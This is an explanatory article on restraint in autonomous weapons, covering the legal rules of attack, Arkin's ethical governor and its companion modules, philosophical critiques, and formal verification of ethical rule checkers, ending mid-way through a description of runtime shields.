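# Ethical governors and learned restraint in autonomous weapons

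## Autonomous weapons and the legal rules of attack

An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. Its crew switch it on and tell it what to look for, where, and for how long. Its sensors and software determine the rest, including when to fire. The law of armed conflict forbids attacks on civilians, soldiers who have surrendered, and other protected people and objects, so a force that uses autonomous weapons needs some way to keep them from firing when an attack would be unlawful.

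Engineers can build in that restraint by adding an ethical governor, a separate module that checks each proposed use of lethal force against written rules and blocks what they forbid. The roboticist Ronald Arkin developed the best-known design. Engineers can instead train the weapon's controlling model not to propose unlawful attacks. Such learned restraint is a disposition not to attack protected people or objects. It is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can read it there as a list of rules. Which design deserves more trust, and whether either can implement the law, depends on what the weapon does between activation and firing and on exactly what the law requires.

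### The definition of September 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. They had no agreed description of these weapons until 4 September 2026, when the Convention's expert group adopted one. The international lawyer Aurel Sari examines it in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The description covers weapons and other technical parts "operating together" if the combination can find, choose and attack a target with deadly results while no human operator intervenes.

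According to a machine-made United Nations transcript of the session, the group's chair read several understandings of the paragraph into the record. Whether a system meets the definition depends on what it can do, regardless of what its designers built it for. It also depends on who picks the target. A system falls outside the definition if the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined a specific group of targets, such as one formation they have located. It falls inside if they name only a category and the system determines which objects to engage. The definition therefore excludes a missile that a gunner locks on to a particular tank but includes a munition set to find tanks.

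An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), specified a "functionally integrated" combination. Sari argues that the final phrase is looser and can cover a network in which one machine spots the target, another validates it and a third fires. On that reading, a rule checker need not be on the munition to be part of the system. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, distinguishes decision-support software that only recommends targets to an officer, because it informs a decision to use force but does not apply force itself.

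### Weapons already in service

Weapons have had this kind of autonomy since at least 1980, when the Phalanx, a radar-guided naval gun, entered service with the US Navy. More than twenty other states have since adopted it. According to Sari, it searches for targets, detects them, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and checks whether the target was destroyed, with no operator input during the engagement. Restraint has been a fairly small problem for such guns because they shoot mostly at missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, adds that the user of these older defensive systems sits close by, understands what will trigger them and can switch them off.

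Autonomy does not require artificial intelligence. A landmine, for example, relies only on a trigger. *What are LAWS?*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), explains that designers can give a weapon set actions for set parameters or use AI to derive its behaviour from data. It lists missile defences, sentry guns and loitering munitions among the weapons with autonomous functions. A loitering munition is a drone with a built-in warhead that circles an area until an operator or its own sensors find a target.

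Machine learning is widening the range of things such weapons can recognise, and Sari expects autonomous targeting to spread to more kinds of targets and places. AFP reported in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) that countries are already developing and using weapons that can select targets and use force on them without a human. That statement is too general to show how often crews actually let the weapon choose the target.

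### One engagement, step by step

A crew might give a loitering munition an area of countryside ten kilometres by ten, two hours of flying time and one category of target, mobile rocket launchers. An engagement has five stages: sense, classify, select, decide and fire.

The munition senses its surroundings with a camera and an infrared detector. Neither an ethical governor nor learned restraint can act on what these sensors miss, such as a family in a cellar.

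Next, a classifier, which is a program trained on labelled examples, gives each input a label and a score. It might label a long vehicle under some trees "rocket launcher, 0.93". The confidence threshold is the score a label must reach before the system treats it as true. With a threshold of 0.90 the vehicle counts as a launcher, and with 0.95 it does not. The score is easy to misread as the chance that the label is right. Suppose the box holds ten launchers and a thousand civilian lorries, and 95 per cent of the launchers but only 1 per cent of the lorries reach the threshold. The munition will then classify nine or ten launchers and about ten lorries as launchers. About half of its targets are civilian, although the classifier is wrong about only one lorry in a hundred. A higher threshold would spare more lorries and miss more launchers.

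Thresholds also turn scores into predicates, which are yes-or-no statements about the scene that a written rule depends on, such as "an ambulance is within 100 metres of the target". A classifier, a map or a human report supplies the answer for every predicate.

The munition then selects among the candidates it has found. Sari describes this as the last part of a longer process. In NATO doctrine, staff narrow a pool of possible targets through repeated legal and operational checks. The autonomous weapon only matches what it detects against a profile that people wrote beforehand, and it has far less information and processing power on board than a headquarters.

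The munition decides what to do using a policy, which in machine learning means a mapping from situations to actions. The policy might return "attack" for a launcher in an open field and "keep circling" for the same launcher in a school yard. Engineers can write a policy by hand or train it. Learned restraint acts at this step and in the selection before it. If training has worked, the policy doesn't propose attacking the launcher in the school yard, so there is no attack to block. An ethical governor acts one step later. It takes the attack that the policy proposes, looks up the predicates used in its rules, and either passes the proposal to the firing mechanism or stops it.

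A munition takes some seconds to dive after it is fired, and a bus may turn into the road in that time. Either kind of restraint therefore has to keep running until the weapon can no longer break off the attack.

A governor can overrule the policy, but both depend on the same classifier. If the classifier labels a crane lorry "launcher, 0.97", the governor's predicate evaluates as true and the attack is allowed, and a policy that takes the label as input has no basis for restraint either. Such errors are more likely under distribution shift, when the data a system receives in use differs from the data it was built and tested on. For example, a classifier trained on pictures of bare vehicles may encounter vehicles under camouflage nets and welded anti-drone cages.

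### The rules of attack

The fullest written statement of the law is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Its duties fall on people and states. According to the expert group's draft of December 2025, the law imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". Whatever an autonomous weapon does, the legal question is whether those who planned, ordered and launched the attack met their duties.

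Distinction is the basic rule. Article 48 obliges the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, at all times, and to direct operations only against military objectives. Under Article 51, civilians are immune from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", so a farmer can be a lawful target while he fires a mortar and a protected person on another day. The article also bans weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective, or whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. Article 52 sets two conditions for an object to count as a military objective. By its nature, location, purpose or use, it must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at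 the time". A rocket launcher meets the first condition by its nature. A bridge may meet both conditions at first, then neither after the front has moved.

Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Article 52 sets a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. If in doubt, the attacker must presume that the enemy is not using them for military action. Neither article defines doubt numerically, so whoever sets a weapon's confidence threshold has to choose a number.

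Combatants can also gain protection. Article 41 forbids attacks on anyone *hors de combat*, or out of the fight: a person who is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or is unable to defend himself because of wounds or unconsciousness. The protection lasts as long as the person commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. It covers anyone whom the attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as out of the fight, a standard that is hard to meet with a machine that was not designed to recognise surrender.

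Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. Article 51(5)(b) treats an attack as indiscriminate if it may be expected to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage, or a combination of these, that would be excessive in relation to "the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both sides of the comparison are forecasts, and the treaty gives no unit for measuring them and no ratio at which harm becomes excessive.

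Article 57 turns these prohibitions into steps that an attacker must take. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and must choose means and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible. They must refrain from an attack if they expect excessive harm, and must give effective warning if the attack may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. If several objectives offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

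Article 57 is hard to apply to a weapon that finds its own target. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) observe in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* that people who launch such a weapon do not necessarily know exactly what it will hit, or where or when. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) suggests that the operator must complete verification of the target before launch. Sari thinks this is impossible. He divides the duty to verify into gathering information, assessing its reliability, characterising the target in law and identifying the individual object, and argues that the duty applies to the actual person or thing under attack. On this view, nobody can finish verifying a particular launcher until the munition has found it, and nobody can finish the proportionality assessment either, because that presupposes a verified target. If Sari is right,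 some of the checking has to happen after launch, and with no human in the loop, the governor or the trained model must do it.

Boulanin and colleagues describe two readings of the law on whether machines may make the judgements required in an attack. Under the first, a force may combine humans and machines as it likes so long as the expected and actual results are lawful, so a sufficiently reliable governor or model would be enough. Under the second, the law also requires humans to evaluate and judge, and a machine could not make the judgements reserved to them, however reliable it was. Boulanin and colleagues find no general answer in the existing rules, but they conclude that users must be able to foresee a weapon's effects, limit them as the law requires, and trace them back to responsible people. These requirements apply to both written rules and trained dispositions.

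### Treaty, custom and orders

As of June 2025, 175 states had ratified the Protocol, according to the Wikipedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it in 1977 but never ratified it. Israel, India and Türkiye have not signed it. Customary law still binds these states. Its rules hold because states generally follow them and accept them as law. According to the ICRC's online casebook, the rules on the conduct of hostilities exist mainly in the Protocol and in parallel as custom, which covers civil wars as well as wars between states. Sari counts the duty to verify targets among the customary rules.

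It is less certain how closely the two bodies of law match, because custom has no single agreed text. In Geneva in September 2026, Türkiye's delegate said the country was ready to join the consensus but did not accept that the text's wording reflects settled custom binding on every state. Two governments could therefore load different rules into the same governor, each believing its own rules to be the law.

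Most armed forces also have rules of engagement, their own orders on when and how their members may use force. These are often stricter than the law and can never permit what it forbids. For example, the law allows an attack on enemy soldiers asleep in their barracks, but a commander who hopes for a ceasefire may order troops to fire only when fired upon. Such orders can change overnight. Staff could add the new order to a governor as another written rule, provided the weapon can determine the facts the rule depends on, in this case who fired first. A trained model would need either further training or a dependable ability to follow instructions that were not in its training.

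## How an ethical governor works

Ronald Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan built a prototype ethical governor at the Georgia Institute of Technology in 2009 and ran it on a simulated drone. The US Army Research Office paid for the project. In his final report to that office, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, Arkin (2009) calls the software an artificial "conscience" that limits what a robot does. It is meant to keep a weapon within legal limits, and is named after James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine's speed within safe limits.

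The ethical governor's designers describe it as an add-on component between the weapons and the controller, the software that proposes the robot's actions. The governor needs little from the controller beyond the proposed action.

### Evidence and certainty

A run begins when the controller proposes a lethal action, such as releasing a bomb at a convoy. If the action breaks a rule, the governor must replace it with the null response, which in the prototype means the drone carries on with its mission. In a later description, by Arkin, Ulam and Wagner in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, the governor can also substitute a different, acceptable response.

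A part called the evidence generator turns the proposed action, the sensor data, the mission's map and any outside intelligence into predicates such as "the target is in a kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility". It writes these to the evidence blackboard, a shared memory that the rest of the governor reads. The generator updates the evidence each time the controller proposes an action, so an attack that was acceptable a moment ago can fail the next check.

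The most important predicate is whether a target is "discriminated". The perception software assigns each possible target a class, such as "combatant", and a certainty value, λ. Before the mission, staff set a threshold, τ, for each class. A target counts as discriminated only if λ reaches τ. If it doesn't, the governor rules out an attack, but the drone can move to get a better look and try again.

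### Prohibitions and obligations

The governor stores each rule as a record. The record gives the rule's type (prohibition or obligation), its legal or military origin, a short and a full description for human readers, a class, and a marker for whether the rule is active on the current mission. The last field is the rule's logical form, which the governor evaluates. The designers give the example of a prohibition on attacking cultural property, whose logical form is "TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark". If both predicates are true, the rule forbids the attack.

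Long-term memory holds prohibitions from the law of war, which stay there from one mission to the next. Two people must authorise any change to them. A separate mission memory holds the rules of engagement, which can include both prohibitions, such as a ban on attacks outside the mission area, and obligations, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged".

The governor then works through these conditions in order:

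1. The robot has authority to use lethal force, military necessity exists, and a person has accepted responsibility.
2. The target's certainty value reaches the threshold.
3. Every active prohibition is false.
4. At least one active obligation is true.
5. A search over weapons and release points finds a strike with an acceptable level of harm.

If any condition is not met, the governor blocks the attack. If the attack is prohibited because the target has surrendered or is wounded, the governor reclassifies the target as a noncombatant and tells friendly forces to take a prisoner. The first published algorithm omitted the fifth condition and went straight from the search to "Engage Target", although a failed search stopped the attack in the accompanying explanation. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner later added the test to the algorithm.

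The fourth condition is unusual because it blocks a lawful attack that nobody has ordered, whereas a soldier who may lawfully shoot is generally free to choose whether to do so. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan argue in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that permission alone is an inadequate basis for killing, and that a written obligation also shows who asked for the attack. How much restraint this adds depends on the orders. An order that "enemy convoys must be engaged" covers every enemy convoy in the area, so the condition then does almost nothing to protect people near one.

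### Choosing a weapon and a release point

An attack that passes the first four tests goes to the collateral damage estimator, which holds figures for each weapon on board. The designers made up all these figures for the demonstration. Against a convoy of two to four vehicles, they gave the chain gun a 2 per cent chance of success, a Hellfire missile 20 per cent, and a GBU-12, a guided 500-pound bomb, 90 per cent. They also set how far structural damage, combatant casualties and noncombatant casualties extend from each weapon's point of impact. These distances are 500, 1,000 and 2,000 feet for the bomb, and 10, 10 and 20 feet for the missile.

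The search starts with the most effective weapon. For every release point from which that weapon would destroy the target, the estimator checks the prohibitions again, since a bomb released there might damage a hospital far from the target. It then estimates the "carnage", which combines structural damage with civilian, enemy and friendly casualties, and keeps the release point with the lowest figure. If that figure is too high for the target's importance, or if every release point breaks a prohibition, the search moves on to a less effective weapon. If no weapon is left, the governor blocks the attack.

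The search finds the least harmful way to use the first weapon that passes and then stops, so it never compares an acceptable bomb with a missile that might kill fewer people.

A table determines how much harm is too much. It links the target's military necessity, on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high), to the most collateral damage that the governor will permit:

| Military necessity of the target | Most collateral damage the governor permits |
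|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

These values are hypothetical too. Levels 3 and 4 permit the same damage, and the table does not give the number of deaths that counts as low or medium. Even with better numbers, such a table might not be able to express the legal rule of proportionality.

The last component is the lethality permitter, the gate between the controller and the weapons. If it receives a suppression signal, it turns the lethal action into a nonlethal one. The governor also reports which rule blocked the attack, so the planning software or a human commander can look for an alternative.

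### The cemetery and the convoy

The designers demonstrated the governor in MissionLab, a simulator for robot missions. The simulated drone carried four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs over an area with two kill zones, where its orders allowed attacks. The designers set the drone's controller to attack every enemy target it recognised, so all the restraint came from the governor. They expected the controller in a real system to have its own ethical limits.

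In the first scenario, the drone finds a muster, or gathering, of enemy soldiers at a funeral. The scenario is based on a real case, reported by the Associated Press in September 2006, in which the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The evidence generator records that the target is discriminated, is a muster, is inside a kill zone and is near a cultural landmark. The cultural-property prohibition therefore applies, and the permitter suppresses the attack. The governor does not go on to check the obligations or choose a weapon.

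The outcome depends on the designers' earlier decision to count a cemetery as a cultural landmark. The legal text in the record lists buildings dedicated to religion, art and science, and historic monuments, but not burial grounds. If the designers had read it more narrowly, this prohibition would not have applied.

In the second, harder scenario, the drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital nearby to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. No prohibition applies to the convoy where it stands, and the obligation to engage enemy convoys applies, so the search begins with the GBU-12. It rejects release points from which the circle of structural damage would reach the hospital, because the law-of-war prohibition protects medical facilities. It also rejects those that would damage the apartment building. It then finds a point that spares both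 buildings, and the governor approves the strike. The taxi is still within the area of possible civilian casualties, so its occupants may die.

A prohibition protects the hospital however important the target is. The apartment building is off limits only because the target's military necessity is too low to justify the damage. If military necessity were at level 5, the table would permit high collateral damage, and none of the prohibitions the designers list for the scenario covers people's homes.

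The designers are also inconsistent about how important the convoy is. They first call military necessity in the area relatively low, level 2 in the table, but then call it moderate in working through the strike. Level 2 permits only low collateral damage, while level 3 also permits medium damage. They describe the expected casualties as low, so the strike would pass either way, but nobody else can check the result without a definition of "low".

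The demonstration tested whether the software reaches the intended decision when given correct facts, and in both scenarios it did. The simulation assumed that the drone had already identified its target with confidence and had the locations of the hospital, the cemetery and the taxi. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that accurate target discrimination was then beyond the state of the art in most situations. Machine vision has improved greatly since, but the demonstration doesn't show how a governor would perform with real sensors or when evidence is missing.

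### Lists, kill boxes and vetoes

Armed forces already have simpler ways to restrain a weapon, and a governor can include them. One is the no-strike list, which names places that nobody may attack. On its own, the list only stops a weapon from aiming at a listed hospital. A governor also rejects a bomb aimed at a convoy if the damage would reach the hospital.

A geographic limit, often called a kill box, confines attacks to a marked area. Inside it, a weapon with no other restraint can attack anything it classifies as a target. Both the funeral and the convoy were inside such areas, but the governor blocked the attack on the funeral and shifted the weapon's release point for the attack on the convoy.

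With a human veto, which the military calls "command by negation", a person watches the weapon and can stop it. The veto works only if that person has a link to the weapon, enough time and enough attention, none of which the governor needs. Its advantage is that a person may notice something no rule covers. In *Robots and respect* (2016), the philosopher Robert Sparrow doubts that combining a veto with a governor would solve the problem. A weapon that has to contact an operator loses much of its speed and its ability to work without communications. If it contacts the operator only in difficult cases, it must first recognise which cases are difficult, and Sparrow argues that this takes the same ethical judgement as resolving them.

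None of these simpler controls requires a positive order for each kind of attack, as the governor's obligation test does.

### After a strike: the ethical adaptor

The governor acts before the robot releases a weapon. A companion module, the ethical adaptor, uses a running total that the designers call "guilt" to restrict the robot further if a strike does more harm than expected. The designers stress that the robot feels nothing and that the word refers only to a number.

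After each strike, the robot estimates the actual damage from its own sensors and from reports by people on the ground. The adaptor compares this estimate with the governor's forecast. If the damage exceeds the forecast by more than a set margin, the total rises. Criticism from operators can also raise it. The total never falls during a mission unless an operator overrides the adaptor. Each class of weapon has its own limit, which is lowest for the most destructive weapons, so the robot loses the use of its bombs first. Once the total reaches a maximum, the robot cannot use any weapons until an operator overrides the block or staff review the mission, but it can still do reconnaissance.

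Arkin and colleagues work through an example in which a drone bombs an enemy unit and expects no civilian harm. The strike kills two noncombatants and badly damages a building. The adaptor multiplies each type of harm by a weight, adds the results and scales the sum by 0.75 because the mission is of medium importance:

0.75 × [(2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 57.75

The 2 is the number of noncombatants killed, with each death given a weight of 1. The 50 is for civilian casualties one step above what military necessity allowed, and the 25 is for structural damage that was also one step too high. At 57.75, the drone can no longer use its bombs, so it attacks its next target with Hellfire missiles. That attack kills more civilians than forecast, the total reaches the maximum of 100, and the remaining weapons shut down.

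The two deaths themselves contribute only 1.5 points to the total, and almost all the rest comes from the error in the forecast. If the governor had forecast the deaths in the taxi correctly, they would not have triggered an increase. The adaptor therefore penalises bad predictions much more than harm. It also reacts less on important missions, where the scaling factor falls to 0.5. A single friendly casualty has infinite weight and disarms the robot at once. The designers chose all these numbers arbitrarily, as placeholders, and a force could choose others. They had not yet built the part that would turn lessons from a mission into new prohibitions.

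### Before a mission: the responsibility advisor

Another companion module, the responsibility advisor, records who has accepted responsibility for an attack. As Arkin and colleagues describe it, the operator logs in with the date of their last training and picks a mission that a commander has already approved. The advisor then displays each obligation to use force, with relevant real cases, and the operator must accept the obligations one by one. The operator also accepts any prohibitions that have changed since that training, then types their name to take responsibility for the mission.

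The advisor also handles overrides. One operator can stop an attack immediately, without giving a reason. Two authorised people, ideally the operator and the operator's superior, must each send a code to order an attack that the governor has blocked. The software first lists the rules that the attack would break, and afterwards it notifies military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to leave out the override for blocked attacks, so that the system can err only by not firing.

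In a small test of the advisor, an experimenter played an inexperienced user and tried to start two missions, one based on the funeral and the other on footage in which a helicopter pilot receives an order to kill a wounded man. The advisor displayed the right rules both times. The test did not examine whether operators who read such screens follow the law better. People who have to tick many boxes before every mission may also stop reading them.

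### Could governed robots do better than soldiers?

Arkin argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that robots could eventually behave better in war than soldiers do, though not perfectly, and that this would save civilian lives.

His first premise is that soldiers often break the rules, even after training. He relies mainly on a survey of American troops in Iraq by the US Army surgeon general's office. It covered 1,320 soldiers and a group of Marines, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*. About 10 per cent of respondents said they had mistreated noncombatants. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of Marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and 17 per cent of all respondents thought that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Fifty-five per cent of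 soldiers and 40 per cent of Marines agreed that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. Angry troops were about twice as likely to behave unethically.

These survey figures support the premise less directly than they seem to. The 10 per cent had unnecessarily hit or kicked a noncombatant or damaged property. An ethical governor checks proposals to use lethal force, which most of this conduct did not involve. The other figures record attitudes. Arkin also cites a more relevant 1975 study of Vietnam veterans. In it, all the men who had been in heavy combat, a third of those in moderate combat and 8 per cent of those in light combat had seen atrocities or taken part in killing noncombatants. These figures combine witnesses with perpetrators, so they do not give a rate of unlawful killing to compare with a robot's.

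The second premise is that a robot need not fire in self-defence. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at a car because he could die if he waits, whereas a commander can accept the loss of a machine. A robot also doesn't feel anger or a desire for revenge. Arkin adds that it need not be prone to "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. He thinks this contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The second premise is probably the strongest part of his case, but it supports remote control almost as well as autonomy, since the pilot of a remotely operated drone is not in danger either. Arkin replies that abuses happen with remote control too, and that distance can numb the people who do the killing.

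The third premise is a forecast that machine perception will become good enough. Arkin expects robots to have better sensors than people and to combine information from more sources, faster. The whole argument depends on this, because a calm robot that cannot tell a civilian from a combatant is no safer than a frightened soldier. He listed perception among the "daunting problems remaining", along with putting the law into a form that machines can use, and wrote that it was too early to tell whether the project would succeed.

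Sparrow thinks the forecast is much more plausible in some settings than in others. Warships, aircraft and tanks often look distinctive to sensors, and few civilians are present in submarine warfare or air combat. He accepts that autonomous weapons might even outperform people in such settings. But this weakens the link with the first premise, because robots are likely to be most dependable where soldiers have the fewest chances to abuse civilians. The troops in the survey were serving among civilians in Iraq, and Sparrow considers reliable discrimination in urban fighting against insurgents unlikely for the foreseeable future.

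Sparrow also questions whether soldiers' actual conduct is the right standard. An officer who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse himself because others kill three. We require people to follow the rules fully, even though they often fail, and Sparrow argues that deploying a machine we expect to break them is acceptable only if nothing matters except the number of deaths. Many people seem to share part of this view. In Arkin's opinion survey for the Army project, 66 per cent of participants wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers, though the typical participant was a young, educated Western man who liked technology.

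### Matthias's objections

The philosopher Andreas Matthias objects to the idea of an ethical governor itself. *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (Matthias, 2011) starts with the comparison to Watt's governor. The owner of a steam engine wants its speed kept within bounds, which is what Watt's governor does. An army wants to win, but an ethical governor that works will sometimes help the enemy, and the army that suffers for it also builds the governor and sets its thresholds. Matthias concludes that this conflict of interests makes effective control impossible in the form Arkin proposes.

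Arkin's best reply is that armies also have reasons to want restraint. He notes that atrocities such as the My Lai massacre in Vietnam damage public support and troops' morale. Armies already run courts martial and employ lawyers who tell commanders what they may not attack. The conflict of interests is still real, and it could do harm through the table of military necessity, because a force that wants more freedom only needs to rate its targets higher. This is a reason for outside control of the settings, and Matthias asks for something similar. In an interview with Reisener and Lehr, *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden* (2012), he calls for independent third parties to design the moral software and for the public to be able to see the code. He regards secret code, written by a few developers for the military, as a transfer of decisions over life and death to people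 beyond democratic control. His objection would be much weaker if states opened the rules to inspection, but he saw no sign that they would.

He also argues that the governor wrongly treats morality as the correction of deviations from a reference action, which leaves no room for conscience or dissent. In the interview he recalls Germans who saved lives by refusing orders under the Third Reich, and he asks what would have happened if the regime had had obedient robots. Arkin can answer that his governor blocks forbidden attacks whoever proposes them, and that he and his colleagues hold that a robot has a responsibility to refuse an unethical order. But the governor can refuse only according to rules that someone has given it. A government that wants to commit atrocities can write different rules, and no soldier will be there to object. I see no technical answer to this within the design.

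Matthias's remaining charge is that Arkin confuses laws, rules of engagement and moral rules. His example in the interview comes from the rules of engagement for Kosovo, which Arkin quotes in a book. One passage protects civilians and civilian objects from attack. Another makes an enemy aircraft a legitimate target when it flies over enemy territory, and Matthias reads this as covering civil airliners. He concludes that contradictory rules cannot guide a machine. The algorithm resolves this particular contradiction, because it checks prohibitions first and blocks the attack if any of them applies. An airliner would be safe as long as the perception software recognised it as one. Matthias's broader point still holds, because rules of engagement serve a commander's purposes in one conflict, and a robot that follows them exactly may act wrongly.

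### The responsibility gap

Matthias had raised a different problem in 2004, which he called the responsibility gap. If a machine learns from experience, its operator can no longer fully predict what it will do, and it seems unfair to blame the operator for the result. Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in 2007, and *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) sets out his argument. Suppose an autonomous weapon bombs soldiers who have clearly tried to surrender. Sparrow argues that the designers are not responsible, because they built the weapon to act in ways they could not predict. The commander is not responsible either, because the weapon, not the commander, chose to bomb them. The machine cannot be responsible, because nobody can punish it. Since the laws of war require someone to be responsible for such killings, he concludes that using the weapon is wrong.

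Arkin and colleagues reply that people can use the advisor to assign responsibility in advance. They also keep the kind of machine learning that worries Matthias out of the ethical modules. The rules are explicit and staff can read them. The adaptor's changes to them take effect only between missions, after the operator has seen them. This is a good answer for the governor itself, but it does not cover the trained classifier that supplies the governor's facts. An operator who has accepted every written rule still cannot foresee which objects the classifier will mislabel.

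Simpson and Müller offer a more general reply, comparing the weapon to a child soldier, who is also not fully responsible for what he does. The adults who armed him are still responsible for what follows, because they knew that he lacked the competence to use a weapon properly. In the same way, those who deploy a weapon that is not competent to make its own decisions remain responsible for its unjust killings.

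Simpson and Müller do find a narrower responsibility gap. Engineers build a bridge to withstand certain loads and floods. If a flood expected once in 300 years destroys it, there may be nobody to blame if the engineers and inspectors did their work and a stronger bridge would have wasted resources. Simpson and Müller think public authorities could set a similar reliability standard for autonomous weapons. Engineers would have to meet it, and commanders would have to stay within the conditions it assumes. Some civilians might still die in failures for which nobody is to blame.

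Simpson and Müller accept such deaths only if the weapon exposes civilians on the other side to less risk than an all-human force would, and if the remaining risk is as low as technology allows. These conditions also answer Sparrow's complaint that only someone who merely counts deaths could accept an imperfect machine, because they require that the civilians who bear the risk are themselves better off. Whether any governed weapon meets these conditions is an empirical question that the simulated funeral and convoy cannot settle.

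## What proofs about rule checkers establish

A governor that handles Arkin's two scenarios correctly may still fail on another. In formal verification, an engineer states a required property in logic and proves that the program has it in every case. The most common method is model checking, in which a tool checks every possible run of the program, or of a simplified model of it, for one that breaks the property. Model checking would probably have caught the missing damage test in Arkin's first published algorithm by finding a run in which the governor fires after a failed search.

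### An aircraft that picks the least bad plan

The computer scientists Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher have done much of the work on proving properties of ethical rule checkers. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), they and their colleagues built an agent that chooses between plans using a ranked list of principles. They tried it on an uncrewed aircraft that has to make an emergency landing. Harming people ranks as worst, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property. A separate planner proposes landing sites and labels each with the principles it would violate. The sites were an empty field, an empty public road, a field with power lines and a field with people in it. A model checker went through every combination of available sites and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft lands on the road only if no empty field is available.

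The theorem is that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". A belief here is just an entry in the agent's memory. The theorem would still hold if the planner wrongly labelled a field empty and the aircraft landed among children playing there.

An aircraft without power has to come down somewhere, so its software needs a way to rank bad options. A weapon can usually hold its fire, as Arkin's governor does, and needs such a ranking mainly after launch, when a munition that breaks off its attack must still crash or explode somewhere.

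### The consequence engine

The roboticist Alan Winfield and his colleagues built a checker called a consequence engine. It intercepts the robot's choice, simulates every available action, and scores the outcome for the robot and for any people nearby. In one version, a safe outcome scores 0, a collision 4 and a fall into a hole 10. If the people are equally safe whatever the robot does, the engine chooses among the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise it chooses the action least dangerous for the people, even if the robot has to bump into someone to keep them out of a hole.

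They tested it on small wheeled robots, with other robots standing in for people. When one "human" headed for the hole, the robot always diverted it. When two did, the robot rescued at least one in about 58 per cent of runs and both in 9 per cent.

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the engine so that a model checker could handle it, in a world of 25 squares. They could not prove that the humans never fall into the hole, because this was false. The hole sometimes lay between the robot and the second human, who fell in with a probability of about 72 per cent. They did prove a narrower result, that if the robot believes the first human is in danger and believes it has a safe path to that human, it never comes to believe that the first human has fallen in.

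Dennis and colleagues then tested the engine without the grid, giving it four unnamed actions and having the model checker attach every combination of four bad outcomes to each, which makes 65,536 cases. The engine never selected an action that it predicted would put a human in the hole unless it predicted the same for all the other actions. This shows that the engine applies its priorities correctly to its predictions. They state that it can do no better than its simulator. It also predicts only one action ahead, so it can move into a position from which every option is bad. A weapon's engine would have to simulate where people will run when they hear a drone, which is much harder than predicting the path of a robot that rolls towards a hole.

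### Correct code, wrong rules

A program can follow its rules perfectly and still do something nobody wanted. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a smart home that was supposed to evacuate its occupants in a fire. They programmed it with the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad consequences. One of its conditions is that a bad consequence must not be the means to a good one. The model assigned a value of +10 to people's safety and −1 to having the lights on, because the lights use electricity. At night people need light to find their way out, so turning on the lights counted as a bad means to a good end, and the system did not evacuate the occupants.

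The code was correct and each line of the model looked sensible. The researchers who built the system could not at first agree on how to fix it. Dennis and Fisher therefore want both a proof that the software implements its rules and tests of whether those rules give the right answer in situations where people agree on what that answer is. A military lawyer who approves a governor's rules one at a time could easily miss an interaction like the one in the smart home. Scenario tests would help, but only with situations somebody has thought of.

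### Shields for learned controllers

The agents described so far choose among a few labelled plans. A trained policy is much harder to verify, because its behaviour depends on an enormous number of parameters. A shield avoids the problem. It is a checker, built from a formal model, that replaces a learned controller's unsafe actions while the system runs, so engineers only have to prove something about the checker. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, give a general method, which in simplified form goes like this:

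1. Model the world as a finite set of states. For each state *s* and action *a*, list every state that could come next, Next(*s*, *a*). The model can be coarse, but it must include everything that can really happen.
2. Mark the unsafe states.
3. Start with *W*, the set of all unmarked states. Remove any state from which no action is certain to stay inside *W*. Repeat until there is nothing left to remove.
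4. While the system runs, allow action *a* in state *s* only if all of Next(*s*, *a*) lies inside *W*. If the policy proposes anything else, substitute an action that passes.

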